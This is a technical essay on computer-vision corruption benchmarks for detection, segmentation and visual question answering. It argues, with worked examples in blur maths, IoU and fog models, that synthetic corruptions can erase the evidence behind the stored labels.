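# Image corruptions that destroy task-relevant detail in detection, segmentation and visual question answering

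## Why a corrupted image can keep its class and lose its answer

A corruption benchmark measures how well a computer vision model handles damaged images. Researchers blur or compress photographs, or add noise or artificial fog, then compare the model's score on these images with its score on the originals. The method became standard in image classification, where the model names the main object in an image. Researchers then applied it to more demanding tasks. In object detection, the model draws a box around every object of certain kinds. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel. In visual question answering, it answers a written question about the image.

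For all of these tasks, a model's output counts as correct when it matches the label, which is the correct output stored for the original picture. Blurring the picture doesn't change the label, but it may make the label much harder for anyone to work out, depending on what the label is. A blur that leaves a scene recognizable as a street can make the closing time on a shop door unreadable.

### The recipe and its assumption

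The usual method of corrupting images comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 object classes. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital effects (contrast changes, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

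Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness using the corrupted image and its original label. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y, where f is the model, x the image and y the label. Corruption robustness is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over the corruptions c.

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object's class more often than a change of brightness does. The benchmark's headline score therefore divides a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an early neural network. This makes the corruptions more comparable, but it doesn't distinguish images that are hard to classify from images that no longer contain enough information to classify. If the object has vanished, AlexNet and every later model will get the image wrong, barring a lucky guess, and the score still counts those errors.

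*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) states the inherited assumption that common corruptions "change the appearance of images without changing their semantic content". This assumption is reasonable when the task is to name the main object. People cope well with blur, snow and pixelation, which was part of the original motivation for ImageNet-C. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) compared people with neural networks over a wide, continuous range of corruption levels and found a bigger gap in object recognition than earlier tests had detected, especially for blur. When people can still name an object that the network can't, the label still fits the image and doesn't explain the network's error.

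Even for object classes, the assumption that corruption preserves the label is less reliable at the highest severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as running from "negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a vision model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because damage that strong often obscures the target object. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) borrows noise, fog, frost and snow from the robustness benchmarks for nearly the opposite purpose, to study how degraded images produce ambiguity and disagreement among classifiers. Both uses are reasonable because whether a corruption preserves the label depends on the image.

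Researchers soon applied this method to other tasks. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the same 15 corruptions at five severities to three detection datasets and scored the predicted boxes against the original boxes. They averaged the scores over all corruptions (mPC) and divided that average by the clean score (rPC). Their set of corruptions is still used. *Robust-GCD* (2026) uses 18 of its 19 families, which include four extra corruptions meant for validation.

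### One street photograph, four labels

Suppose a photograph of a shopping street is 1,000 pixels wide. One pedestrian is close to the camera and another is at the far end of the street. A shop sign shows the shop's name in letters 40 pixels high and, underneath, its opening hours in characters 10 pixels high. Four bicycles lean against a rack, partly hiding one another. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving less weight to those further away. A blur with a width, or sigma, of 2 pixels makes this photograph look soft but doesn't ruin it.

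The blur barely affects the first task, naming the scene. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, in *80 million tiny images*, shrank colour photographs to 32 × 32 pixels and asked six people to sort them into 15 scene categories, including "street" and "inside city". Accuracy fell by only 7% relative to full resolution. At that size one pixel covers a stretch of about 30 pixels in the street photograph, so the shrinking removes far more detail than a 2-pixel blur. Torralba (2009), in *How many pixels make an image?*, reports that people can name four or five of the objects in such thumbnails with 80% accuracy.

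It is harder to judge whether every pedestrian can still be boxed. The near pedestrian is 300 pixels tall and easy to box. The far one is 20 pixels tall and 8 wide, and a viewer may still be fairly sure that somebody is standing there, but much of that confidence comes from the surrounding street. In the tiny-image experiments, people recognised the smallest objects almost entirely from context and could not identify the same pixels when they were cut out of the scene. Context may be enough to establish that a person is present, but the stored label is a box, which also requires locating the person's edges.

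Detection scores depend on those edges because they use intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect agreement. If the blur leads a viewer or a model to place the far pedestrian's box 2 pixels too far to the left, the boxes share 6 × 20 = 120 pixels and together cover 200, so the IoU is 0.6. The same 2-pixel error on the near pedestrian, whose box is 120 pixels wide, gives an IoU of about 0.97.

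Average precision (AP) turns such matches into a score for the whole test set. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the labelled objects that it has found. The detector assigns a confidence to each box, and counting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. AP is the average of precision over all levels of recall. Whether a box counts as right depends on an IoU threshold. Michaelis and colleagues use a threshold of 50% for PASCAL VOC, one of their three datasets. For the other two, they follow the stricter convention of the COCO dataset, which averages AP over thresholds from 50% to 95%. The far pedestrian's misplaced box counts as right at 50% but fails most of the stricter thresholds.

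For the shop sign, the question is when the shop closes, and the gold answer (the stored correct answer) is 16:00. Context helps little, because the street would look the same if the shop closed at 18:00. The viewer has to read the characters, which are the smallest things on the sign.

The blurred photograph still clearly shows bicycles, but to count four of them, a viewer has to tell each bicycle from the one behind it by wheel rims and handlebars a few pixels wide. If the blur hides one boundary, the whole answer is wrong, even when the other three bicycles are clear.

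### What the scene contained and what the image still shows

Scene truth is what was in front of the camera, and corrupting the file doesn't change it. If the shop closes at 16:00, it still does after the image is blurred. Image evidence is what a viewer can establish from the given image alone, and corruption can remove it. Annotators normally write labels while looking at the clean image, so the evidence supports the label at that point. Label preservation means that a viewer can still establish the original label from the corrupted image.

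The corresponding idea for questions is answerability, which is whether a viewer can get the answer to a given question from a given image. It depends on both the question and the image. At the same sigma and severity level, a viewer of the blurred street photograph can answer "What kind of place is this?" but perhaps not "When does the shop close?" Because the corruption doesn't depend on the question, a benchmark's builders can't certify it as harmless once and then reuse it on any set of questions.

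Blur can affect the closing time in three ways. If the characters stay legible, the label still holds and a wrong answer is a model error. If the blur closes the gap in the 6, the sign appears to read 18:00, so the image supports a different answer, which a careful viewer will give with some confidence. If the whole line becomes a grey smear, viewers cannot establish an answer. Similarly, the bicycles can remain four distinct frames, look like a clear group of three, or merge into a tangle that could be anything from two to five.

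Corruption can make an image support a different answer, and this is easy to underestimate because the image may not look uncertain. *Researchers develop new image-recognition software* (2008) reproduces a demonstration by Antonio Torralba of MIT, who pasted the same low-resolution shape into several blurry scenes. Viewers see a bottle, a phone, a person, a shoe or a car, depending on the surroundings. At most one of those readings could match what the shape originally was.

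A benchmark that keeps the original label scores every answer against it, even when the corrupted image no longer supports that label. If corruption makes the closing time on a sign appear to read 18:00, a model that answers 18:00 gets no credit. If the time is smeared beyond reading, a model that declines to answer also gets no credit, but one that guesses a common closing time will sometimes be right. The total drop in score therefore mixes information loss, where the evidence is gone from the image, with model fragility, where the evidence is still there but the model fails anyway.

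### Why small things go first

The effect of blur on small print can be worked out. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradual ones to fine ones that alternate between light and dark every few pixels. The frequency f of a pattern is its number of light-dark cycles per pixel. A Gaussian blur of width sigma multiplies the contrast of each pattern by

exp(−2π² sigma² f²)

The frequency enters as a square inside an exponential, which is very unforgiving. A pattern twice as fine has four times the exponent.

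Vision scientists measure the detail needed for reading in cycles per letter, the number of light-dark alternations across the width or height of one letter. Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, masked letters with noise and concluded that people identify them through a single visual filter tuned to one band of frequencies. Young and Smithson (2014), in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions*, centre that band at 3 cycles per letter, which they describe as consistent with the earlier result.

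This example assumes that reading requires 3 cycles per character and that the Gaussian blur has a sigma of 2 pixels. The letters in the shop's name are 40 pixels in size, so 3 cycles per letter is 0.075 cycles per pixel, and a pattern at that frequency keeps about 64% of its contrast. The characters in the opening hours are 10 pixels in size, so the frequency is 0.3 cycles per pixel, and about 0.08% of the contrast remains. In an 8-bit greyscale image, which has 256 brightness levels, a pattern at this higher frequency that originally ranged from black to white varies by about a fifth of one level after the blur.

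| Letter height | Contrast left at 1 cycle per letter | At 2 cycles | At 3 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 95% | 82% | 64% |
| 20 pixels | 82% | 45% | 17% |
| 10 pixels | 45% | 4% | 0.08% |

Some people may still be able to read the opening hours. Readers prefer a band of frequencies centred on three cycles per letter, but they can manage with less. Kwon and Legge (2011), in *Spatial-frequency cutoff requirements for pattern recognition in central and peripheral vision*, measured the lowest cutoff frequency at which 18 students could still identify blurred single letters with 80% accuracy. In central vision, it was 0.90 cycles per letter for lowercase and 1.14 for uppercase. As the table shows, a 10-pixel letter keeps nearly half its contrast at 1 cycle per letter.

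Their filter was not Gaussian, but it can be roughly compared with a Gaussian blur by matching the frequencies at which each halves contrast. Their filter does this at its cutoff frequency, and a Gaussian blur with a sigma of 2 does it at about 0.094 cycles per pixel. This puts the 80% mark at letters of about 10 pixels for lowercase and 12 for uppercase. The opening hours are therefore close to the limit, and less thoroughly lost than the 3-cycle calculation alone suggests.

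The limit for a real sign is probably worse than that, because the students saw one black letter at a time, on plain grey, and knew that it was one of 26. *Unresolvable Pixels Contribute to Character Legibility* (Ohnishi and Oda, 2020) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 cycles per letter for reading sentences at normal speed, and at 2 cycles the 10-pixel characters keep 4% of their contrast. *Higher contrast requirements for recognizing low-pass–filtered letters* (Kwon and Legge, 2013) reports that heavily blurred letters need higher contrast for recognition, so faded paint would make the sign even harder to read. If digits behave like letters, and a viewer gets each of four digits right 80% of the time independently, the viewer reads the whole closing time correctly only about 41% of the time. Errors in digits are also harder to notice, because a misread digit usually produces another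 valid number, while spelling often reveals a misread letter in a word.

In theory, blur alone destroys nothing, because the Gaussian factor gets very small but never reaches zero. Given sigma and the blurred brightness values to unlimited precision, software could divide every pattern by its factor and recover the original photograph exactly. This means multiplying the 3-cycle pattern by about 1.6 for the 40-pixel letters, which is harmless, but by about 1,200 for the 10-pixel characters. The stored file holds whole brightness levels, so each value has a rounding error of up to half a level, and the restoration multiplies those errors and any camera noise along with the signal. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that ImageNet-C files have also been through light JPEG compression, which adds more error. Rounding and noise make the loss permanent, starting with the detail that the blur has weakened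 most.

Other corruptions also remove detail, and most of them affect small things most. *Robust-GCD* contrasts noise with blur, noting that noise mostly adds variation. That variation obscures detail. Averaging reduces noise, but less so over small areas. Over a uniform patch of 40 × 40 pixels, independent noise falls to a fortieth of its strength, but over 10 × 10 pixels it falls only to a tenth. Downscaling merges neighbouring pixels and discards the differences between them. Three cycles need at least six samples, so shrinking the street photograph to a quarter of its width, which leaves the opening hours 2.5 pixels tall, removes the 3-cycle pattern. Enlarging the image afterwards does not restore it.

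JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily, often to zero. A 10-pixel digit spans only a few such blocks. Fog blends the scene with a pale veil, which squeezes the brightness differences together until rounding or noise swallows them. In real fog the veil thickens with distance, so the far pedestrian, already the smallest, fades first. (The fog in ImageNet-C is a randomly generated cloud pattern and takes no account of distance.)

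Occlusion destroys detail most directly. Snowflakes, mud on the lens or a pasted logo replace pixels, and sharpening cannot recover what was behind them. A blot 15 pixels across hides a small part of a nearby pedestrian but most of a distant one.

Corruptions at the same severity level can reduce performance by very different amounts. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) built *SnapBench*, a benchmark for phone searches in which a user photographs something and asks what it is. They damage the photographs with 15 operations at three severities and keep the target and labels fixed, so that any change in performance is due to the damage. When they inspected about 1,000 failed searches, they repeatedly found that the damage had destroyed the detail needed to identify the target. At the highest severity, cropping and downscaling lowered the share of searches in which a correct item came first by 26.8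 percentage points, averaged over four models, while rotation and other changes of geometry lowered it by 7.9.

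## COCO-C: boxes around small and hidden objects

Michaelis and colleagues built their Robust Detection Benchmark on three datasets that detection researchers already used. PASCAL VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes contains street scenes filmed from a car. COCO-C applies 15 corruptions at five severities to COCO's 5,000 validation photographs, producing 375,000 corrupted images. Each corrupted image has the same boxes as the original photograph.

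If P(c, s) is a detector's score under corruption c at severity s, its mean performance under corruption (mPC) is

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

and its relative performance under corruption (rPC) is

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

All five COCO-C severities count equally, from the mildest to the most destructive, but not every study uses all of them. Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, tested only at severity 1, while *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports results at severity 3. An object is much more likely to have disappeared from the image at severity 3 than at severity 1.

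### Three datasets, three scores

Michaelis and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Score | Clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | AP at an IoU of 50% | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO | AP averaged over IoUs of 50–95% | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes | AP averaged over IoUs of 50–95% | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

The researchers call the PASCAL images rather simple and link the low figure for Cityscapes to its many small objects. That fits what blur and noise do to fine detail, but the comparison is only suggestive because the scenes, classes and training also differ between datasets. The detector made 64 passes over the Cityscapes training images and 12 over each of the others, and the researchers resized the images differently for each dataset. PASCAL also has a more forgiving score, which matters a good deal for small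 boxes, as the geometry below shows.

Comparing objects within one dataset is a cleaner test. Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, pixelated COCO and found that detectors held up better on objects of at least 96 × 96 pixels than on those of at most 32 × 32. About 42% of COCO's objects fall in the smaller group. To pixelate an image, they divided its height and width by 2 to the power of the severity, then enlarged it to its original size. An object 32 pixels square therefore keeps 4 × 4 samples at severity 3 and 2 × 2 at severity 4, which is probably too few for anyone to draw an accurate box.

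Even so, information loss can't explain the whole drop in scores. On the same pixelated COCO images, the largest version of the GLEE detector, after its first stage of training, kept 88% of its clean score (50.8 fell to 44.7), while the smallest version of YOLO-World kept 14% (37.5 fell to 5.3). Most of what YOLO-World missed must still have been in the images, since GLEE found it.

Michaelis and colleagues make a more sweeping claim in their introduction, where they describe Faster R-CNN missing objects in added snow that are "still clearly visible to a human eye". That may well be true of the illustrated example, but the paper reports no experiment in which people looked for objects in the corrupted images. The human evidence it cites comes from classification, which doesn't require finding every object or drawing its edges.

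### How a box fails

In the simplest failure, the object vanishes. At pixelation severity 4, a distant bird 16 pixels across shrinks to a single sample that nobody could tell from a leaf. The correct answer under the stored label is still a box around a bird.

Blur can also merge neighbouring objects. If two sheep, each 16 pixels square, stand side by side and blur fills the 2-pixel gap between them, a viewer might reasonably draw one box, 34 pixels wide, around both. Its IoU with either original box is 256/544, or 0.47, which is too low even for the 50% threshold. The scoring program therefore records one false alarm and two missed sheep, although the box covers both animals.

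Sometimes an object stays visible but its class becomes unclear. A dark shape on a distant road is clearly a vehicle, but it could be a car or a truck, which are separate classes in COCO. Detection benchmarks score each class separately, so labeling a car as a truck counts as a false alarm for trucks and a miss for cars, even if the box is perfectly placed.

The most common trouble may be that the edges move. Blur spreads an outline over several pixels, and the viewer has to guess where the object ends. For a square box with sides of s pixels, an error of d pixels both across and down gives

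IoU = (s − d)² / (2s² − (s − d)²)

The table works this out for an error of 2 pixels, along with how many of COCO's ten IoU thresholds the box still passes.

| Side of box | IoU after a 2-pixel error on both axes | COCO thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.62 | 3 of 10 |
| 32 pixels | 0.78 | 6 of 10 |
| 96 pixels | 0.92 | 9 of 10 |
| 200 pixels | 0.96 | 10 of 10 |

This is also why the PASCAL score is hard to compare with the other two. A detector might draw perfect boxes around 16-pixel objects in clean images, and make only this 2-pixel error, every time, in corrupted ones. Its rPC would be 100% with PASCAL's score but 30% with COCO's, because its boxes would pass only three of COCO's ten thresholds.

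A two-pixel error is also easy to make. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-annotate the clean COCO validation images and counted 7,736 misaligned boxes, 21% of the original total. Annotators evidently have trouble agreeing on edges even without added blur.

One of the 15 corruptions, elastic transform, moves the objects themselves by warping the image, but the boxes stay where they were. A detector that correctly locates a small object in its new position can therefore lose credit. The error is in the label, so improving the detector would not fix it.

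### When most of the object is already hidden

Partly occluded objects need separate treatment because their annotated size is a poor measure of how much of them is visible. If only a pedestrian's head shows behind a parked car, in a patch 20 pixels square, a box around the visible part covers 400 square pixels. A box that includes the annotator's guess at the rest of the body might measure 40 × 120 pixels and cover 4,800. The visible evidence is the same 400 pixels in both cases, and a smear or snowflake over that patch removes all of it.

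COCO contains both kinds of label. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) found that annotators sometimes left the occluding object out of an occluded object's outline and sometimes drew the outline straight across it. The two boxes for the pedestrian would have an IoU of 0.08, so a detector that follows one convention gets no credit under the other. Corruption adds to this problem because a viewer has to estimate the hidden body's position from the visible head, and can't place the box at all if the head is lost.

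Pathak and colleagues found that overlap between objects had hardly any effect on how well detectors coped with pixelation, a result they call counter-intuitive. This doesn't show that mostly hidden objects survive corruption, because they measured overlap as the IoU between two boxes, which is a poor guide to how much of an object is hidden. The IoU is the same for the object in front, which is fully visible, and the one behind. It is also tiny whenever the objects differ greatly in size. If a cup's 20-pixel-square box lies inside a person's 200-pixel-square box, the IoU is 0.01, even if the person's arm covers half the cup.

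Some benchmarks add occlusion to existing images. He, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, transferred clouds from satellite pictures onto clear aerial photographs of ships, vehicles and other objects. A ship stays visible under thin cloud, but thick cloud can cover it completely, and its label then marks an object that is in the scene but can't be seen in the image.

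### The ceiling on honest recall

Suppose a test set has 100 labelled people, and corruption makes 25 of them impossible to see. A detector that reports only visible people can reach at most 75% recall. If it finds all 75 and makes no false detections, its AP at a single IoU threshold is also about 75. With a clean score of 100, its rPC would be 75%, and a reader would naturally attribute the 25% drop to a weakness in the detector.

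Suppose another detector draws the same 75 boxes and adds 25 low-confidence guesses where people tend to be, such as behind a steering wheel. If 10 of the guesses overlap a hidden person's box well enough to count, recall rises to 85%. If these hits are spread evenly among the guesses, AP rises to about 84, because wrong boxes at the bottom of the confidence ranking barely lower it. The second detector looks more robust, although it gets no more information from the image.

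Guessing raises the score less for tiny objects, because a guessed box of the right size around a 16-pixel object has to land within about 3 pixels on both axes to reach an IoU of 50%. It helps mainly with larger objects and with objects whose surroundings closely fix their position, like a tie under a chin.

The obvious remedy is to leave the 25 invisible people out of the scoring. A detector that reports only the visible people would then get a perfect score, and guesses about the others would add nothing. Detection benchmarks can already do this with ignore regions. COCO divides objects into small (under 32 × 32 pixels in area), medium (up to 96 × 96) and large. When its scoring program calculates AP for small objects, it ignores the others, so detecting a large object neither raises nor lowers the score.

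COCO also has crowd regions. Annotators marked up to ten objects of a class individually in each image and painted over the rest with a brush. The scoring program doesn't count detections inside the painted area as errors. KITTI, a driving dataset recorded with cameras and a laser scanner, has "DontCare" areas, where annotators left objects unlabelled, for example because they were too far from the scanner. Its scoring program ignores detections there too.

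Labelling choices have large effects on scores. Penquitt and colleagues labelled every visible object in KITTI's training images, including those in the DontCare areas, which raised the number of objects from 39,597 to 63,348. For the same images and detector output, the AP of RT-DETR, a detector trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5 against those labels to 27.3 against the new ones. The DontCare areas don't account for the whole drop, because the new annotation also changed other boxes and the labels used for training left out many distant objects.

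All these ignore regions describe the clean image. COCO-C has none for objects that a corruption has hidden, though the ACDC dataset of real bad-weather driving has something comparable for individual pixels. Someone has to look at the corrupted images to find hidden objects, because size alone can't identify them: a small object may survive a change of brightness, and a large one may disappear behind snow. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), a detection benchmark made of unaltered photographs, shows how strict such a check can be. Annotators judged whether each object was blurry or occluded and whether its class was obvious, and only 18.1% of the images remained after this filtering. A check might also remove some of COCO's labels for the clean images, because *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) found objects there so blurry that they "probably should not have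 been labeled".

### COCO-Degradation measures the damage to the picture

Software that could tell from the pixels when a corruption is too severe would save a lot of work. Michaelis and colleagues looked for a link between the size of a corruption and the harm it does, using only PASCAL. Pixel error had a correlation of 0.45 with rPC, which means that, surprisingly, detectors did slightly better under corruptions that changed the pixels more. Fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave local shapes in place, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels but does great harm. Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, had the expected positive correlation with rPC, at 0.48. With only 15 corruptions, neither correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

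Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured damage much more widely in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. Their benchmark, COCO-Degradation, applies 59 operators at five severities to the COCO validation images. Nineteen come from the ImageNet-C family, 24 come from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 imitate faults in real cameras, such as a damaged sensor or a failing cable. For each operator and severity, they report SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) converts the average squared pixel error into decibels, and a higher value means less change. LPIPS compares the two images using the internal features of a neural network, and a higher value means more change.

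The measurements show that a severity level means little by itself. Two of the operators are called "Gaussian blur", one from ImageNet-C and one from ARNIQA, a model that rates image quality.

| Severity | ImageNet-C blur: PSNR | LPIPS | ARNIQA blur: PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 0.171 | 50.0 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 0.316 | 35.6 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 0.402 | 27.4 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 0.462 | 24.2 | 0.300 |
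| 5 | 20.8 | 0.544 | 21.3 | 0.491 |

ARNIQA's blur has no measurable effect at severity 1, and at severity 3 it only matches the mildest ImageNet-C blur. A paper that reports robustness to "Gaussian blur, severity 3" could be using either the ARNIQA or the ImageNet-C scale.

The tables also contain some odd values. Five of the 24 image-quality operators, including impulse noise and colour blocks, have a PSNR of 50 at every severity, which Becker and colleagues say indicates either an almost unchanged image or a measure at its limit. If the images are almost unchanged, any detector will look robust to those operators. Elastic transform has a lower PSNR at severities 1 and 2 than at 3 to 5, so by that measure its milder settings change the image more. At severity 5 the two blurs have similar PSNR and LPIPS, but their SSIM losses are 0.032 and 0.393, which makes it doubtful that the two sets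 of SSIM values are on the same scale.

None of these measures tests label preservation, and Becker and colleagues say themselves that they "do not directly measure task relevance". One reason is that they average over the whole picture. Consider a photograph of 640 × 480 pixels with a pedestrian 16 pixels square, and erase the pedestrian by changing each of those 256 pixels by 100 brightness levels. The mean squared error over the whole image is 256 × 100² / 307,200, or about 8.3, and the PSNR is

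10 log₁₀(255² / 8.3) ≈ 39 decibels

That PSNR is higher than those of almost all corruptions in the ImageNet-C family. The mildest brightness change has a PSNR of only 21.7 and would probably leave the pedestrian in plain view. A PSNR cut-off would therefore reject the harmless image and accept the one with the missing person. Measuring the damage inside each box would help, but software would still have to identify which changed pixels a viewer needed.

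### AegisBench looks for people from the air

Detecting small objects is especially important in search and rescue, where a detector scans drone pictures for a missing person. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tests three detectors on two sets of aerial photographs. HERIDAL shows wilderness from high altitude in frames of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels, with 337 people in the test images. SARD shows staged rescue scenes from lower down, here at 640 × 640 pixels, with 1,097 people. Nine corruptions, each at three severities, imitate floods, wildfires, storms and the dust after an earthquake. The confidence threshold for reporting a person stays fixed at the value that worked best on clean validation images, as it would on a real flight.

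Most of these people are medium-sized by COCO's standard, including 327 of the 337 in HERIDAL, but they are small relative to the frame. This matters because the blur grows with the frame. The paper's printed results don't separate recall by the size of the person, but the results for motion blur give a good idea of what happens when the damage is larger than the target.

| | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
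| Clean recall, range over three detectors | 0.745–0.792 | 0.879–0.891 |
| Length of blur at severity 1 | 36 pixels | 6 pixels |
| Recall at severity 1 | 0.003–0.107 | 0.772–0.792 |
| Length of blur at severity 3 | 100 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Recall at severity 3 | 0.000–0.003 | 0.329–0.478 |

Vinaykumar and Kamasani warn against attributing this to altitude, since the HERIDAL blur is several times longer relative to the people. They also write that the clean boxes "stay exactly valid", because apart from a tiny ripple in the flood water the corruptions change only appearance. This is correct about the scene, since nobody has moved, but blur changes the area a person covers in the image. A person 50 pixels wide, blurred sideways over 100 pixels, becomes a faint streak about 150 pixels long. A box drawn around the streak would have an IoU of about 0.33 with the original label. The benchmark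 requires 0.5, so it would count the person as missed.

In the main result, all three detectors found nobody in either dataset at the highest low-light severity, which keeps 4.5% of the light and adds sensor noise. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ask whether the people are still recoverable from the pixels, which most corruption benchmarks don't test. Their evidence is indirect. At the mildest low-light setting on HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people while RT-DETR found none, so the images contained much of the evidence a detector needs. They also trained the SARD detectors further on the two milder levels of darkness, and recall at the highest level rose from zero to between 0.06 and 0.19. Some signal must therefore survive even at that level, though they concede that this doesn't settle how much.

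The published settings allow a rough estimate for a person who differs from the ground by 20% of full brightness. After the light loss, the difference is 0.9%, while the constant part of the added noise has a spread of 2.8% per pixel. Averaging over a region 50 pixels square cuts that noise to about 0.06%, so a blob the size of a person could still stand out. Over a patch 5 pixels square, the noise only falls to about 0.6%, which is close enough to the 0.9% difference to make a hand or a face hard to make out. This estimate leaves out the other noise in the model and the rounding in the stored file, both of which obscure the person further. A viewer might still be able to tell that something is there, but not that it's a person.

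Vinaykumar and Kamasani inspected the rain by eye to confirm that its severity increased, but they report no test of whether people could find the labelled persons in the corrupted images. They also ran one detector on 300 real night photographs from another drone dataset, where it found 2 of 759 people. Unlike the synthetic images, these photographs have no daylight versions, so annotators presumably saw most of the 759 people in the dark. The failure there therefore looks more like model fragility than lost detail, although the city scenes also differ from anything in the detector's training images.

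In AegisBench, Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude that detections mostly disappear under corruption and seldom drift. On SARD, when a detector found the same person before and after corruption, the two boxes usually agreed closely, with an average IoU of at least 0.77 in every condition. However, the comparison only includes boxes that still matched the label at an IoU of 0.5, so a box that had drifted further would count as a disappearance.

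### Nobody seems to have redrawn the boxes

The direct test would be to ask people to draw boxes around what they see in the corrupted COCO images, without showing them the originals. No such re-annotation appears to have been published. The closest work, by Penquitt and colleagues, uses clean images, but it gives a fair idea of what re-annotating the corrupted ones would involve.

Annotators first clicked on every possible object of a class, over three rounds, including uncertain and partly visible ones. Other annotators drew boxes around the clicked points. Then at least 11 people judged the class of each boxed object, and they could answer "can't solve" if it was ambiguous or unrecognisable. The share of votes for each class became the label. On a corrupted image, a rise in "can't solve" votes would measure information loss almost directly.

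Boxes around small objects are uncertain even in clean images. The number of labelled objects in COCO's validation set rose from 36,781 to 51,487. The researchers count 16,219 missing boxes when they include every size and require half the votes, but only 2,685 when they require a height of at least 40 pixels and 80% agreement. Missing boxes also affect rPC, because finding an unlabelled object in a clean image counts as a false alarm. If corruption then hides the object, the false alarm disappears and precision rises only because the detector no longer finds the object.

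Anyone repeating the exercise on corrupted images would have to word the question carefully, because annotators were more likely to choose a class when it was suggested to them along with the box. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggestion raised the proposed class's share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points, which a statistical correction reduced to 7.2. Showing people the old box on a blurred image and asking "Is this a cup?" would probably exaggerate how many cups are still recognizable. The votes also cover only the class. To measure how far corruption shifts where people draw the edges, several people would have to draw each box independently, which Penquitt and colleagues ruled out on clean images because of the cost.

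## Cityscapes-C and Foggy Cityscapes: street scenes damaged by software

Redrawing boxes on corrupted images would be slow, and redrawing masks would be slower because a mask gives a class to every pixel. Annotators sorted the roughly two million pixels in each 2,048 × 1,024 Cityscapes image into 19 classes, including road, pole, traffic sign, person and rider. Pixels that fit none of these classes are labeled "void", and the scoring program ignores them. When software blurs or fogs an image, the copy keeps the original mask, including the labels for poles at the far end of the street.

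A segmentation model has to assign a class to every pixel, even where nobody could tell what is there, while a detector can leave out a box when it finds nothing. The usual segmentation score, mean IoU (mIoU), also measures area, whereas AP counts objects. The scoring program pools the pixels of the whole test set to compute one IoU per class, then averages over the classes.

IoU is measured by area, so missing distant objects barely lowers it. A pedestrian 200 metres away looks a tenth as tall and a tenth as wide as one at 20 metres, and so covers a hundredth of the area. Suppose a test set has 100 pedestrians at each distance, and a model misses all the distant ones but segments the rest perfectly. Its IoU for persons would fall only to 0.99, while the recall of a detector that missed the same pedestrians would fall to 50%. Small shifts in a mask lower IoU more for thin objects, even close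 to the camera. If the mask of a 6-pixel-wide pole is 2 pixels too far to one side, its IoU is 0.5.

### Fog that thickens with distance

Cityscapes-C runs generic filters, fog included, over the picture as if it were a flat surface. Foggy Cityscapes, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) introduced in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, uses distance. Cityscapes comes with pictures from two side-by-side cameras, from which software can estimate how far away each surface is. The fog then follows a standard optical model:

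observed colour = scene colour × t + fog light × (1 − t)

t = exp(−β × distance)

The transmission t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera, and β sets the thickness of the fog. Two surfaces at the same distance receive the same amount of fog light, so the difference between their colours is multiplied by t. By convention, visibility ends where t falls to 5%, at a distance of 2.996/β.

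| β per metre | Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m | At 100 m | At 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% | 37% | 13.5% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% | 13.5% | 1.8% |

A pedestrian 200 metres away is about 20 pixels tall in a Cityscapes picture. If, on a scale from 0 to 255, the pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 60, the wall just behind has 120 and the fog has 220, then in the lightest fog the coat comes out at 161 and the wall at 183, which is still a clear difference. In the thickest fog, they come out at 217 and 218. Trousers with a brightness of 80 also come out at 217, so the figure has no internal detail left. If the nearest thing behind the pedestrian is instead a building 400 metres from the camera, the background comes out at 220, three levels brighter than the pedestrian. The mask labels the pedestrian's pixels "person" in every version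 of the picture.

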